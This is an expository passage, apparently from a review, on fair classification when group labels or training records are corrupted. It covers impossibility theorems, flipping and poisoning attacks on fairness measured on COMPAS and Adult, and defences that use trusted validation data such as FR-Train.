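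Celis and colleagues extend their guarantee to nasty noise, where the adversary can also invent features. The second test would then exclude the certificate rules from earlier examples. With α = 0.1% and m = 0.5%, ten invented certificate holders make up 0.1% of a file of 10,000, far below the required 0.4%.

Their Theorem 4.3 holds when α is less than m/2. Apart from sampling error, the learned classifier's risk is at most 2α above that of f*, and its true ratio is at least

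τ − 8ατ / (m − 2α).

If the classifiers do not use the group as an input, false group entries do not change any decisions or measured errors, so the loss of accuracy disappears.

For the employer with m = 0.005 and τ = 1, the guarantee allows the ratio to fall 0.17 short of equality if one group entry per 10,000 records is false. With five false entries per 10,000, it allows any ratio. With m = 0.1, it takes 100 false entries per 10,000 before the guarantee allows any ratio.

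Celis and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. No learner can guarantee an excess risk below α, and one that keeps the shortfall in the ratio below about α/(20m) has an accuracy of at most 19/20 in the worst case. But the constants are far apart. For the employer with one false entry per 10,000, the lower limit on the shortfall is 0.001, while the guaranteed upper limit is 0.17.

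### Why the minimum m matters

If m can be arbitrarily close to zero, the adversary can defeat any learner at any positive corruption rate. A simplified version of the proof by Celis and colleagues uses three colleges and 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom belong to the minority.

| College | Applicants | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,990 | all |
| 2 | 4,990 | none |
| 3 | 20 | none |

The minority applicants come from two of the three colleges, ten from each, so there are three possible populations, one for each pair of colleges. The adversary can turn any one into any other by changing 20 group entries, or 0.2% of the records, so it can give the learner the same file in all three cases.

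A deterministic classifier must treat minority applicants from at least two of the three colleges alike. If the minority comes from those two colleges, the classifier invites either all minority applicants or none. An accurate classifier invites about half of the majority, so the ratio is about one half in the first case and zero in the second. Yet in each population, some classifier achieves a ratio of almost 1 with at most ten mistakes by inviting the minority applicants from only one of their two colleges. The learner could guarantee a ratio of 1 by inviting everybody, but it would then misclassify about half of all applicants.

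The same argument works at any corruption rate if the minority is small enough. Theorem 4.4 of Celis and colleagues therefore rules out any guarantee of both a ratio above one half and an excess risk below one half, unless m has a known positive minimum. The theorem applies to classes of classifiers that can make every combination of decisions on three inputs in each of two groups, which includes common decision trees. This example doesn't work against randomised classifiers, because tossing a coin for every minority applicant gives a ratio close to 1 in all three populations.

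### Tests on COMPAS and Adult

Celis and colleagues tested their learner on 6,172 COMPAS records, with gender as the protected attribute. Their two adversaries falsified 3.5% of the gender entries by selecting people of one gender whom a fair classifier would reject and recording them as the other. One adversary selected people the classifier would reject correctly, and the other selected people it would reject by mistake.

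On clean test data, a learner that ignored fairness had an accuracy of 0.67 and a ratio of 0.80 under both attacks. The new learner had a ratio of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.60 under one attack, and a ratio of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.61 under the other. The loss of accuracy is considerable, since a classifier that accepts everybody is right about 55% of the time.

The Adult dataset contains census records of about 45,000 people, and the task is to predict which of them earn more than $50,000. Women with such incomes make up less than 4% of the records, so an adversary who could change 4% of the group entries could record all of them as men. Celis and colleagues falsified 1% of the entries. Their learner achieved a better ratio than one that ignored fairness, with a small loss of accuracy, and performed about as well as three methods designed for random errors. At 1.5%, one of those methods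 did better than their learner, probably because the simulated attack was milder than the worst case their learner guards against.

The advantage was clearer on synthetic data with 1,000 records. With groups of equal size and 5% false group entries, the new learner's accuracy was 0.999, compared with 0.80 for the method from *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), which assumes random errors. When one group shrank to 15% of the data, that method's accuracy fell to about 0.68, while the new learner's stayed above 0.99.

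### Making an unfair classifier look fair

*Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) calculates how many records an adversary must change to make a particular classifier of its choice look perfectly fair. The adversary chooses which records to change and can alter their groups and labels, but not their features.

For demographic parity, let R0 and I0 be the numbers of rejected and invited minority applicants, and R1 and I1 the same numbers for the majority. The adversary needs to change only group entries, and the number required is

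|R0 × I1 − I0 × R1| / max(R0 + R1, I0 + I1).

The earlier classifier invites 10 of 100 minority applicants and 3,960 of 9,900 majority applicants. The formula gives (90 × 3,960 − 10 × 5,940) / 6,030, or about 49. If the adversary records 49 invited majority applicants, about 0.5% of all records, as members of the minority, the measured rates become 39.6% and 39.7%, which hides the gap of 0.30.

Dividing by the size of the file gives the required corruption rate:

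α = P0 × P1 × gap / max(overall rejection rate, overall invitation rate).

The denominator is between 1/2 and 1, so hiding a given gap for a small group takes a corruption rate between P0 × gap and 2 × P0 × gap. Hiding the same gap for a group a tenth as large takes roughly a tenth as many false entries.

The same formula applies to equal opportunity, but it counts only suitable applicants. Suppose the classifier invites 10 of 20 suitable minority applicants and 3,200 of 4,000 suitable majority applicants. Recording seven of the rejected suitable minority applicants as majority members reduces the measured gap from 0.30 to 0.03.

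Jo and colleagues prove that this attack is optimal when the target is the one classifier with the lowest risk in the class. Their classifiers do not use the group as an input, so the target keeps the lowest measured risk after the attack. A learner that selects the most accurate classifier with no measured gap will then choose the target. For any other target, the adversary may first have to falsify labels to make that target the most accurate.

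They tested the attack on 6,000 synthetic records, with group membership falsified in 3.2% of them and equal opportunity as the fairness criterion. Among suitable people, they compared each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate and took the larger difference as the gap. An ordinary learner had an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.19.

| Fair learner | Accuracy on clean data | Gap on clean data | Accuracy after attack | Gap after attack |
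|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fairness constraint | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Celis and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| FR-Train, which uses clean validation data | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The attack made all three learners more accurate because it partly or wholly undid their fairness constraints. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Random false labels instead lowered both the accuracy and the gap of every learner.

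The learner of Celis and colleagues did worst, returning to the accuracy and gap of the ordinary learner. Jo and colleagues explain that it relaxes its fairness test to allow for corruption, so the target passes easily. This result does not contradict the guarantee. Only half of the records have favourable labels, so m cannot exceed 0.25 for equal opportunity. With m that low, the guarantee excludes no ratio at 3.2% corruption.

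### Random errors in group membership

When group entries are wrong at random, a learner can often correct for them. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, assume that the people recorded in the wrong group are a random sample of their true group. Let u be the fraction of the recorded minority who really belong to the majority, and w the fraction of the recorded majority who really belong to the minority. If the true acceptance rates are F0 and F1, the recorded minority's rate is (1 − u)F0 + uF1, and the recorded majority's is wF0 + (1 − w)F1. Subtracting one from the other gives

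measured gap = (1 − u − w) × true gap.

For the online form that put 99 majority applicants in the minority, u is 99/199 and w is zero, so the measured gap was about half the true one. An employer that wants a true gap of at most 0.10 can require a measured gap of at most 0.05. Lamy and colleagues point out that existing methods can estimate u and w from the noisy data.

The correction works because the errors shrink every classifier's gap by the same factor, so the fairest classifier still looks fairest. In the college example, random errors in 1% of the group entries would affect about one of the 100 applicants from the two small colleges, and it would still be clear from the file which college the minority attended. The adversary can hide this only by concentrating its changes on those colleges.

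The ratio α/P0 now determines how much data the employer needs, and no longer sets a limit that more data can't overcome. If a fraction α of the applicants are majority members recorded as minority members, and both groups' acceptance rates are near one half, the employer needs about 1 + α/P0 times as many records to match the precision of a correct file. When α is 1%, this is twice as many for a minority of 1% and eleven times as many for a minority of 0.1%.

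If the errors are not random, the correction can be badly wrong. Suppose the classifier invites all 99 of the misrecorded majority applicants. The measured invitation rate is then 55% for the minority and 39% for the majority. An employer who applied the correction would conclude that the classifier favours the minority by 31 percentage points, when it actually favours the majority by 30. In the COMPAS tests, the method of Lamy and colleagues reached a ratio of 0.97 under one attack but no more than 0.84 under the other.

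*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that holds even when the errors are not random. If a classifier accepts every recorded group at the overall rate, a true group's acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and recorded groups. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a member's features and label fall in any given set. When errors leave a group's size unchanged, the distance is at most the fraction of its members recorded elsewhere. The same number of errors therefore allows a larger difference for a smaller group. If ten of 100 minority applicants swap recorded groups with ten majority applicants, the bound is 0.10 for the minority and 0.001 for the majority.

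Wang and colleagues offer two ways to enforce fairness for the true groups. The first requires the classifier to be fair for every possible group within the given distance. This is safe but can be very cautious, and Celis and colleagues construct a case in which it leads to accuracy close to one half. The second uses a separate dataset containing both true and recorded groups to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. It is less cautious but assumes that the errors follow the same pattern in both datasets.

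More recent methods also depend on how the errors arise. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), which concerns how well a classifier ranks people from different groups, uses an image-and-text model to estimate how often people in photographs are recorded in the wrong group. The estimate assumes that errors don't change the groups' overall frequencies, which is false if an adversary falsely records many people as minority members. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), a method for compressing training data lost fairness only gradually as the group entries became noisier, although the effect was stronger on one of the datasets.

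### Bias with a known structure

A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the damage without any estimate of the error rates. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider data in which suitable members of a disadvantaged group are missing or labelled "unsuitable", while the other group's data are correct. They assume that the most accurate classifier accepts the same fraction of each group and has the same error rate in each, with its errors spread evenly.

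Suppose there are 180 minority applicants, and two thirds of the suitable ones are missing from the file at random.

| Decision of the best classifier | Suitable, true number | Unsuitable, true number | Suitable, in the file | Unsuitable, in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Reject | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

On the file, the best classifier makes 40 mistakes about the minority, while rejecting every minority applicant makes only 30. A learner that only minimises measured risk would therefore reject them all. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint, because it invites two thirds of the file's suitable applicants in each group. To satisfy it, a classifier that rejects the whole minority would also have to reject every suitable majority applicant, which would cause far more mistakes.

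Demographic parity works less well here. The best classifier invites 42% of the minority applicants in the file (50 of 120) and 50% of the majority applicants, so it looks unfair. Blum and Stangl found that demographic parity recovers the best classifier under narrower conditions than equal opportunity does.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show exactly when equal opportunity succeeds. Let q be the best classifier's error rate, k₁ and k₀ the fractions of suitable and unsuitable minority members who remain in the file, and v the fraction of the remaining suitable members labelled unsuitable. With unlimited data, the learner recovers the best classifier if and only if

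P1(1 − 2q) + P0((1 − q)(1 − 2v)k₁ − qk₀) > 0

P1(1 − 2q) + P0((1 − q)k₀ − q(1 − 2v)k₁) > 0.

They prove that the same conditions are sufficient when the error rate varies between people but never exceeds q. They also derive conditions for demographic parity.

In this setting, a smaller minority makes recovery easier. The terms multiplied by P0 cannot fall below −P0, so both conditions hold whenever P1(1 − 2q) exceeds P0. For a minority of 1%, this holds if the best classifier's error rate is below 49.5%, however severe the bias. The large, correctly recorded majority prevents the learner from choosing a classifier that treats suitable people badly, although a real employer would still need enough records of minority applicants to learn which ones to invite.

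This result depends on the bias affecting all suitable minority applicants at the same rate, whatever their features. If the missing applicants all came from one college, the remaining ones would no longer represent the suitable minority, and the measured equal-opportunity gap could again be misleading. *GFLC* (2025) instead tries to correct labels whose error rates differ between groups.

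## What poisoning experiments on real datasets found

The theorems describe the worst case on populations constructed to produce it. Since 2020, several research groups have attacked ordinary learners on real datasets and measured how biased the resulting classifiers were.

Most of these experiments add false records to a clean training set instead of rewriting part of it. They report the number of false records per clean record, usually written ε, which is the same as η. An ε of 0.1 corresponds to a corruption rate α of about 9%, and an ε of 1 to 50%. These rates are much higher than the 1% or less in most of the hiring examples. The protected groups are also much larger, at 19% to 50% of the records.

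The experiments reuse a few datasets, mainly COMPAS, Adult, a German credit-risk dataset, and a drug-use survey used to predict whether someone has ever taken cocaine.

### The first attacks on fairness

Earlier poisoning attacks were designed to cause as many errors as possible. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) instead searched for false records that make the trained classifier reject more members of a disadvantaged group and accept more members of the advantaged one.

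One experiment tested a poisoning attack on logistic regression, which bases its decisions on a weighted sum of the features, using data on 6,167 people from COMPAS. As more false records were added, the demographic parity gap widened, while accuracy fell more modestly. An older attack aimed only at accuracy affected the gap much less.

The attack also worked when the attacker could not see the real training data and had to prepare the false records on a substitute model. Once false records exceeded about 20%, this version became erratic and reduced accuracy enough for somebody to notice. At 20%, α/P0 is between about 0.4 and 1, depending on whether race or gender defines the groups.

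False records designed to bias logistic regression also biased support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers. They had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which split the data using a series of yes-or-no questions.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, introduced two more attacks and tested them on the German, COMPAS and drug datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. Their influence attack maximises the sum of the classifier's error and the covariance between people's group and their distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Their anchoring attack places false records close to real people of the same group but with the opposite label, which pulls the classifier's decisions about similar people towards the wrong label.

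The influence attack damaged fairness the most. It outperformed the objective of Solans and colleagues, as the anchoring attack usually did. The corruption rate α ranged from about 9% to 50%, so α/P0 for the smaller gender group was between 0.2 and 1.0 on the drug data, where the groups are almost equal, and between 0.5 and 2.6 on COMPAS, where the smaller group is 19% of the data.

Both papers show their fairness results only as graphs, so the exact gaps before and after the attacks are not available. The results of Mehrabi and colleagues were also hard to reproduce. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce them from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the published code. They found support for three of the five main claims and noticed that changing the rule for when to stop the attack changed how well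 it worked. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a study with the same title, confirmed most of the claims and published a list of corrections. A third team, Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), published *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*, whose prefix marks it as a failed replication. The finding that poisoning can widen the gap seems secure, but the ranking of the attacks is less certain.

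### Learners that enforce equalized odds

The learners in those two studies were not trained to be fair. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether a fairness constraint makes a learner more or less vulnerable to poisoning. They used equalized odds. They compared the groups' acceptance rates separately among suitable people and among unsuitable people, and took the larger difference as the gap.

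They compared ordinary logistic regression with two fair learners. One keeps the measured gap within a chosen tolerance during training. The other uses the coin-toss correction of Hardt and colleagues to bring the measured gap to zero.

The attacker picks records that increase a weighted sum of the learner's error and the measured gap. The sampling attack can only add real people's records with their true labels, while the labelling attack can also reverse the labels. The following table shows the gap on clean test data at a corruption rate of 9%, using the most damaging optimised attack in each case.

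| Learner | COMPAS, no attack | COMPAS, sampling | COMPAS, labelling | Adult, no attack | Adult, sampling | Adult, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Exact equality | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

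Without an attack, the constraints reduce bias. Under attack, the learner with the strictest constraint, exact equality, becomes the most biased, and on COMPAS its gap is about twice the unconstrained learner's. It also loses more accuracy. On COMPAS, the labelling attack reduced its accuracy from 87% to 68%, and the unconstrained learner's from 94% to 85%.

The reason is the size of the groups that equalized odds compares. The smaller racial group makes up 40% of the COMPAS training data, but its members with a positive label make up only 7.2%, or about 152 of 2,111 people. The attacker adds 211 records, and the most effective attacks put most of them in this subgroup.

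A simple calculation gives a gap close to the 0.53 and 0.55 that Chang and colleagues observed. Suppose an accurate classifier accepts all 152 genuine members of the subgroup and rejects all 211 added ones. Its measured acceptance rate for the subgroup is 152 out of 363, or 42%. A learner that must equalise the measured rates can do so by lowering the other group's rate to 42%. It still accepts every genuine member of the subgroup, so the true gap is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

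This explanation fits their other findings. The unconstrained classifier got nearly all the added records wrong, so it effectively ignored them. The learner with a tolerance of 0.01 classified about 20% of them correctly, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many. With a fairness constraint, the larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one, because the learner matched the distorted rate by making worse decisions about the larger group.

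The table overstates the contrast between the learners because Chang and colleagues designed their most damaging attacks for the fair learners and report no gap for the unconstrained learner under those attacks. They do report results for all four learners under one sampling attack, which was designed for the unconstrained learner. On COMPAS, it produced gaps of 0.26 with no constraint, 0.19 with a tolerance of 0.1, 0.30 with a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.27 with exact equality. The two strictest learners lost their whole advantage, but their gaps were not much larger than the unconstrained learner's.

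The data were also unusually favourable to the attacker. Chang and colleagues first removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest for a trained classifier to classify, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 67% to 94%. They then gave the attacker access to the removed records, which made up four fifths of its supply. The sampling attack therefore adds many genuine but atypical cases to the training data that are absent from the test data, and it might do less harm if the test population included them.

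### Learners that enforce demographic parity

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, ran similar experiments on COMPAS with demographic parity as the constraint. They prepared the data in much the same way and again added one false record for every ten clean ones, but used support vector machines instead of logistic regression. Their attacker can choose how much weight to give accuracy and fairness, and can add real records, reverse labels or alter a single feature.

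The table gives the demographic parity gap on clean test data. The second column shows the largest gap among the 21 attack variants compared.

| Constraint | Gap without attack | Largest gap under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.07 |
| Tolerance 0.10 | 0.169 | 0.219 | 0.05 |
| Tolerance 0.07 | 0.107 | 0.183 | 0.08 |
| Tolerance 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
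| Exact equality | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.01 |

Here the strictest learner remained the fairest. Van and colleagues conclude that a stricter demographic parity requirement makes a learner less vulnerable, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found for equalized odds. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the attacks widened the gap by roughly the same amount for all four learners with a tolerance. The stricter ones ended with smaller gaps mainly because they started with smaller gaps. The comparison also lacks an unconstrained learner. Each figure is an average of only five runs on 528 test records, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

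Still, we would expect the two criteria to behave differently, because they measure rates over groups of different sizes. Demographic parity counts everybody in the smaller group, about 40% of the records, so α/P0 is only 0.23 and the false records can shift the group's measured acceptance rate by at most 0.20. Under equalized odds, the relevant subgroup is 7.2% of the records, so the ratio is 1.3 and the same false records can shift the measured rate by up to 0.58. A fairness constraint is dangerous when it makes the learner depend heavily on a rate that the attacker can control, and at this corruption rate the attacker had little control over the acceptance rate of a group this large.

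The comparison between types of attack also agrees with the theory. Reversing labels did not consistently change the demographic parity gap compared with only adding real records, as expected, since the gap is measured without using labels. For the learners with a tolerance, altering features clearly did more damage than reversing labels or adding real records.

Van and colleagues also tested equalized odds, and their results show how much the measured gap depends on the details of the experiment. Their version of the sampling attack by Chang and colleagues produced a gap of 0.16 against the learner that enforces exact equality, while Chang and colleagues had reported 0.53. Both teams used the same dataset, correction method and proportion of false records, but they used different underlying classifiers and may have set up the attack differently in other ways. Van and colleagues' own strongest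 attack produced a gap of 0.20.

They also varied the amount of poison. With a tolerance of 0.07 under equalized odds, the gap without an attack was 0.086. The table shows the gaps for three of their attacks, all set to target mainly accuracy.

| False records per 100 clean ones | Adding real records | Reversing labels | Altering features | Possible shift in the smallest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
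| 2.5 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.107 | 0.68 |

The attacks hardly changed the demographic parity gap at the two lowest poisoning levels, although the false records could in principle have shifted the smallest subgroup's measured rate by 26 to 41 percentage points. An attack with a different goal might have changed the gap more.

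### The most recent attack

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) try to produce a classifier that accepts everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Their attack uses a substitute model to find people whose predicted outcomes don't fit this pattern, then adds copies of these people's records with labels that fit it. At each stage, it chooses the group where new records should widen the disparity most.

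There is a proof that a naive Bayes classifier will eventually decide by group membership alone if the attacker can add unlimited records of a suitable kind. The proof does not give the number of records needed, so experiments are needed to measure the effect of a realistic number.

They tested four unconstrained learners on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, again with gender as the protected attribute. The next table shows how much the demographic parity gap increased when the attacker added as many records as the clean file contained (α = 50%). The last column is for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each record the majority label of the most similar training records.

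| Dataset | Share of smaller group | α/P0 | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 32% | 1.6 | +0.27 | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Drug use | 50% | 1.0 | +0.78 | +0.79 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| COMPAS | 19% | 2.6 | +0.78 | +0.77 | +0.78 | +0.11 |

These increases are very large, but even larger ones are possible in theory. In Konstantinov and Lampert's construction, a corruption rate of 24% to 33% is enough to force an excess gap of 1 for groups of these sizes. The attacker has far more false records than it needs, so the results are weak evidence of how the damage depends on the group's share. With logistic regression, the increase is almost the same for a group with a 19% share as for one with a 50% share.

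The damage is easier to cause in this experiment than in the theorems because the classifiers, unlike Konstantinov and Lampert's, receive each person's group as an input and can learn to copy it directly. The damage is also easier to spot, because the attack reduced accuracy in every case, by between 0.04 and 0.42. Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy and the necessary fraction of false records as small, but neither description fits the results at this level of poisoning. They report results for smaller amounts of poison only in graphs.

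To compare the new attack with older ones, they reran the random version of the anchoring attack and, from many candidate sets of false records, kept the one that most harmed fairness. This attack increased the parity gap by 0.37 to 0.61 against logistic regression, but changed it by between −0.06 and +0.03 against decision trees. With the same number of false records, the new attack widened the gap of the same decision trees by 0.58 to 0.78. An attack's failure may therefore mean that it is the wrong attack for that learner, rather than that the learner is robust.

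Chan and Tong leave learners with fairness constraints to future work, so the evidence on whether such constraints help or harm still comes mainly from the 2020 and 2021 studies and the group-flipping attacks of Jo and colleagues.

### Does the damage grow as the group gets rarer?

In theory, the damage at a fixed corruption rate should grow roughly as 1/P0 until there are as many false records as group members. For equalized odds, P0 is replaced by the share of the smallest combination of group and label. The best available comparison uses the learner that enforces exact equality, because Chang and colleagues and Van and colleagues both attacked it at a corruption rate of 9%.

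| Experiment | Relevant share | α divided by that share | Gap without attack | Largest gap under attack | Possible shift in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, demographic parity (Van and colleagues) | 40% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds (Van and colleagues) | 7.2% | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds (Chang and colleagues) | 7.2% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
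| Adult, equalized odds (Chang and colleagues) | 2.6% | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The damage was smallest where the relevant group was largest, as the theory predicts. But in attacks by the same team, the damage was smaller for the rarest subgroup, high-earning women in Adult, than for the subgroup in COMPAS. The attacker in Adult had to build its records from real people's features, and the number of high-earning women was limited. In the sampling attack, it ran out of them at 7.7 added records per 100 clean ones, short of the full ten. The two datasets also differ in size, features and how well a classifier can separate the labels, so this comparison neither confirms nor refutes the 1/P0 growth.

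Research on subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker tries to cause errors in one small part of a dataset, has covered many more groups, but it measures lost accuracy or missed diagnoses instead of demographic parity. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that a subpopulation's size alone is not strongly correlated with how easily an attacker can harm it. Its position relative to the rest of the data also matters, and the attack is easier if misclassifying the subpopulation requires only a small change to the classifier's overall fit.

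*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data. Models with more parameters were more vulnerable, but attacks on small groups defined by meaningful characteristics often had little effect. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect rare groups to be easy targets. If a learner treats each subpopulation separately and assigns it the most common label, an attacker needs to reverse only slightly more than half of that subpopulation's labels. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, this is about 0.5% of the dataset. Real models, however, share what they learn across groups, so correct records of similar people elsewhere in the data can outweigh a few false labels.

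*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning on a set of 26,684 chest X-rays, targeting 17 groups of patients defined by age, sex or both. The team relabelled a chosen fraction of one group's pneumonia cases as healthy, trained a neural network on the altered data and counted missed diagnoses. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. Group size does not fully explain the pattern, because among the groups defined by both age and sex, males under 20 were the most vulnerable and females under 20 the least. The team left out patients over 80 because there were too few to give reliable results.

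This design cannot test the predicted growth, because the attacker falsifies the same fraction of every group's pneumonia labels. If pneumonia is equally common in two groups and one is half as large, it receives about half as many false labels, so the corruption-to-share ratio stays roughly constant. The vulnerability score also compares each group with all patients. A large group has more effect on the overall average, so it appears less affected than a small group with the same number of extra errors per patient.

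No published experiment seems to have measured how the demographic parity gap changes when a protected group's share of a real dataset varies and the corruption rate stays fixed. The closest is the test on synthetic data by Celis and colleagues, in which shrinking one group mainly affected accuracy.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on Adult, which has about 16,000 women and 33,000 men. The researchers could draw training sets of 20,000 people in which women make up 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% or 1%, while keeping the distribution of features and incomes within each sex unchanged. In each set, the attacker could rewrite a random 1% of the records, or about 200. The largest possible shift in the women's measured acceptance rate would then be 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.17, 0.34 and 0.50, respectively.

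Experimenters should test on 5,000 women and 5,000 men, whatever the share of women in the training data. The measured demographic parity gap would then have a standard error of at most one percentage point. If only 1% of the test set were women, the measured gap would be far too noisy.

The experiment would need several other precautions:

- The researchers should repeat every training run without poison, because a learner with only 200 genuine records of women may treat them badly even when all the data are correct.
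- They should prepare the attack afresh for each share and each learner, and try more than one attack, since an attack that works against a group of 50% may be a poor choice against a group of 1%.
- They should include learners with and without a demographic parity constraint, and give both the same poisoned files as well as files designed for each.
- In a second series, they should reduce the corruption rate in proportion to the share of women. If α/P0 governs the damage, the extra gap should then stay roughly constant.

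If the theory describes typical data as well as the worst case, halving the share of women should nearly double the extra gap at first, and the growth should slow as the share approaches 1%. A flat result would be harder to interpret, because the attacks might be too weak or the classifier might learn enough about the women from the men's records to limit the damage. Neither explanation would contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns only the worst case.

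## What trusted records and multiple data sources add

The impossibility theorem applies to a learner that has only one dataset, of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert point out this assumption and contrast it with research in which the learner also has a small trusted dataset. Extra information helps because the adversary must make two different populations look identical, and the learner can tell them apart using a single reliable fact about where they differ.

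In the four-college example, the file contains records of suitable minority applicants from college 3, which are genuine in one population and invented in the other. The employer could check any one of these records by contacting the applicant. If the record is genuine, the college-3 rule is right, and if it is invented, the college-4 rule is right. An employer that did not know which records mattered could instead verify a random sample of new applicants. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including somebody from one of the two small colleges.

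### How large a trusted sample has to be

Real problems rarely depend on a single record, so an employer would normally use a trusted sample to estimate acceptance rates. At 95% confidence, the number of minority records it needs is

m = 1.96² × F(1 − F) / E²,

where F is the minority's acceptance rate and E is the margin of error. For a rate near 50% and a margin of five percentage points, m is about 384. If the minority makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample must contain about 38,400 people to include that many.

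Sampling the two groups separately takes far fewer people. About 768 from each group, or roughly 1,540 in all, are enough to estimate the demographic parity gap to within five percentage points. This requires a reliable way to find minority members, and participants must be typical of their group. If they are not, the estimate will be biased, and a larger sample will not reduce that bias.

These figures are for one classifier chosen in advance. By a standard bound, about 1,660 minority records are enough to estimate the minority's acceptance rate to within five percentage points for 100 unrelated classifiers at once.

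Even a small trusted sample can be more informative than a large corrupted file. When the corruption rate and the minority share are both 1%, false records can shift a true acceptance rate of 50% by 25 points. Sixteen verified minority records give a margin of error of about the same size. If the corruption rate is 0.1% and the minority share is unchanged, the possible shift falls to 4.5 points, and it takes about 460 verified minority records to get a margin of error that small.

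The employer can still use the corrupted file to measure accuracy. Suppose a learner minimises risk + λ × gap, measuring the risk on the corrupted file and the gap on the trusted sample. If the corrupted file is very large, the true value of this objective for the chosen classifier is at most 2α + 2λε above the lowest in the class, where ε is the largest sampling error in the gap for any classifier in the class. This bound no longer has the term that grew with α/P0, and ε shrinks as the trusted sample grows.

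### Checking every record of a rare group

Although a small group's data is easy to corrupt, checking all of it takes little work. In the hiring example, the employer could verify all 199 or so minority records and delete the false ones. An adversary who expected this could still add false majority records, but these would move the majority's acceptance rate by only about one percentage point.

Checking the minority's records works against the malicious adversary because random marking leaves nearly all the genuine ones in place. It fails against an adversary that can choose which group entries to change and moves the 50 rejected minority applicants into the majority, because the minority records that remain are all genuine. To notice the change, the employer would also have to check a sample of the majority's records, about one in 200 of which would list the wrong group.

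### FR-Train

An early method that uses trusted data during training comes from Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*. It trains a classifier against two other models, called discriminators:

- The fairness discriminator tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's prediction. If it can do no better than chance, the predictions are independent of the group, which is demographic parity.
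- The robustness discriminator tries to distinguish training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from clean validation records, paired with their true labels.

The classifier minimises its prediction error plus a weighted penalty for each discriminator's success. FR-Train also gives more weight to training records that the robustness discriminator scores as likely to be clean.

To test the method, Roh and colleagues reversed the labels of 10% of the training records, all from one gender, choosing those that would reduce accuracy the most. The clean validation set was 5% as large as the training set. They measured fairness as a ratio of acceptance rates, as Celis and colleagues did, so 1 means equal rates. The table shows each result on clean and then on poisoned training data.

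| Learner | COMPAS ratio | COMPAS accuracy | Adult ratio | Adult accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Reweighted records | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Fairness discriminator only | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.77 → 0.56 |
| FR-Train | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.81 |

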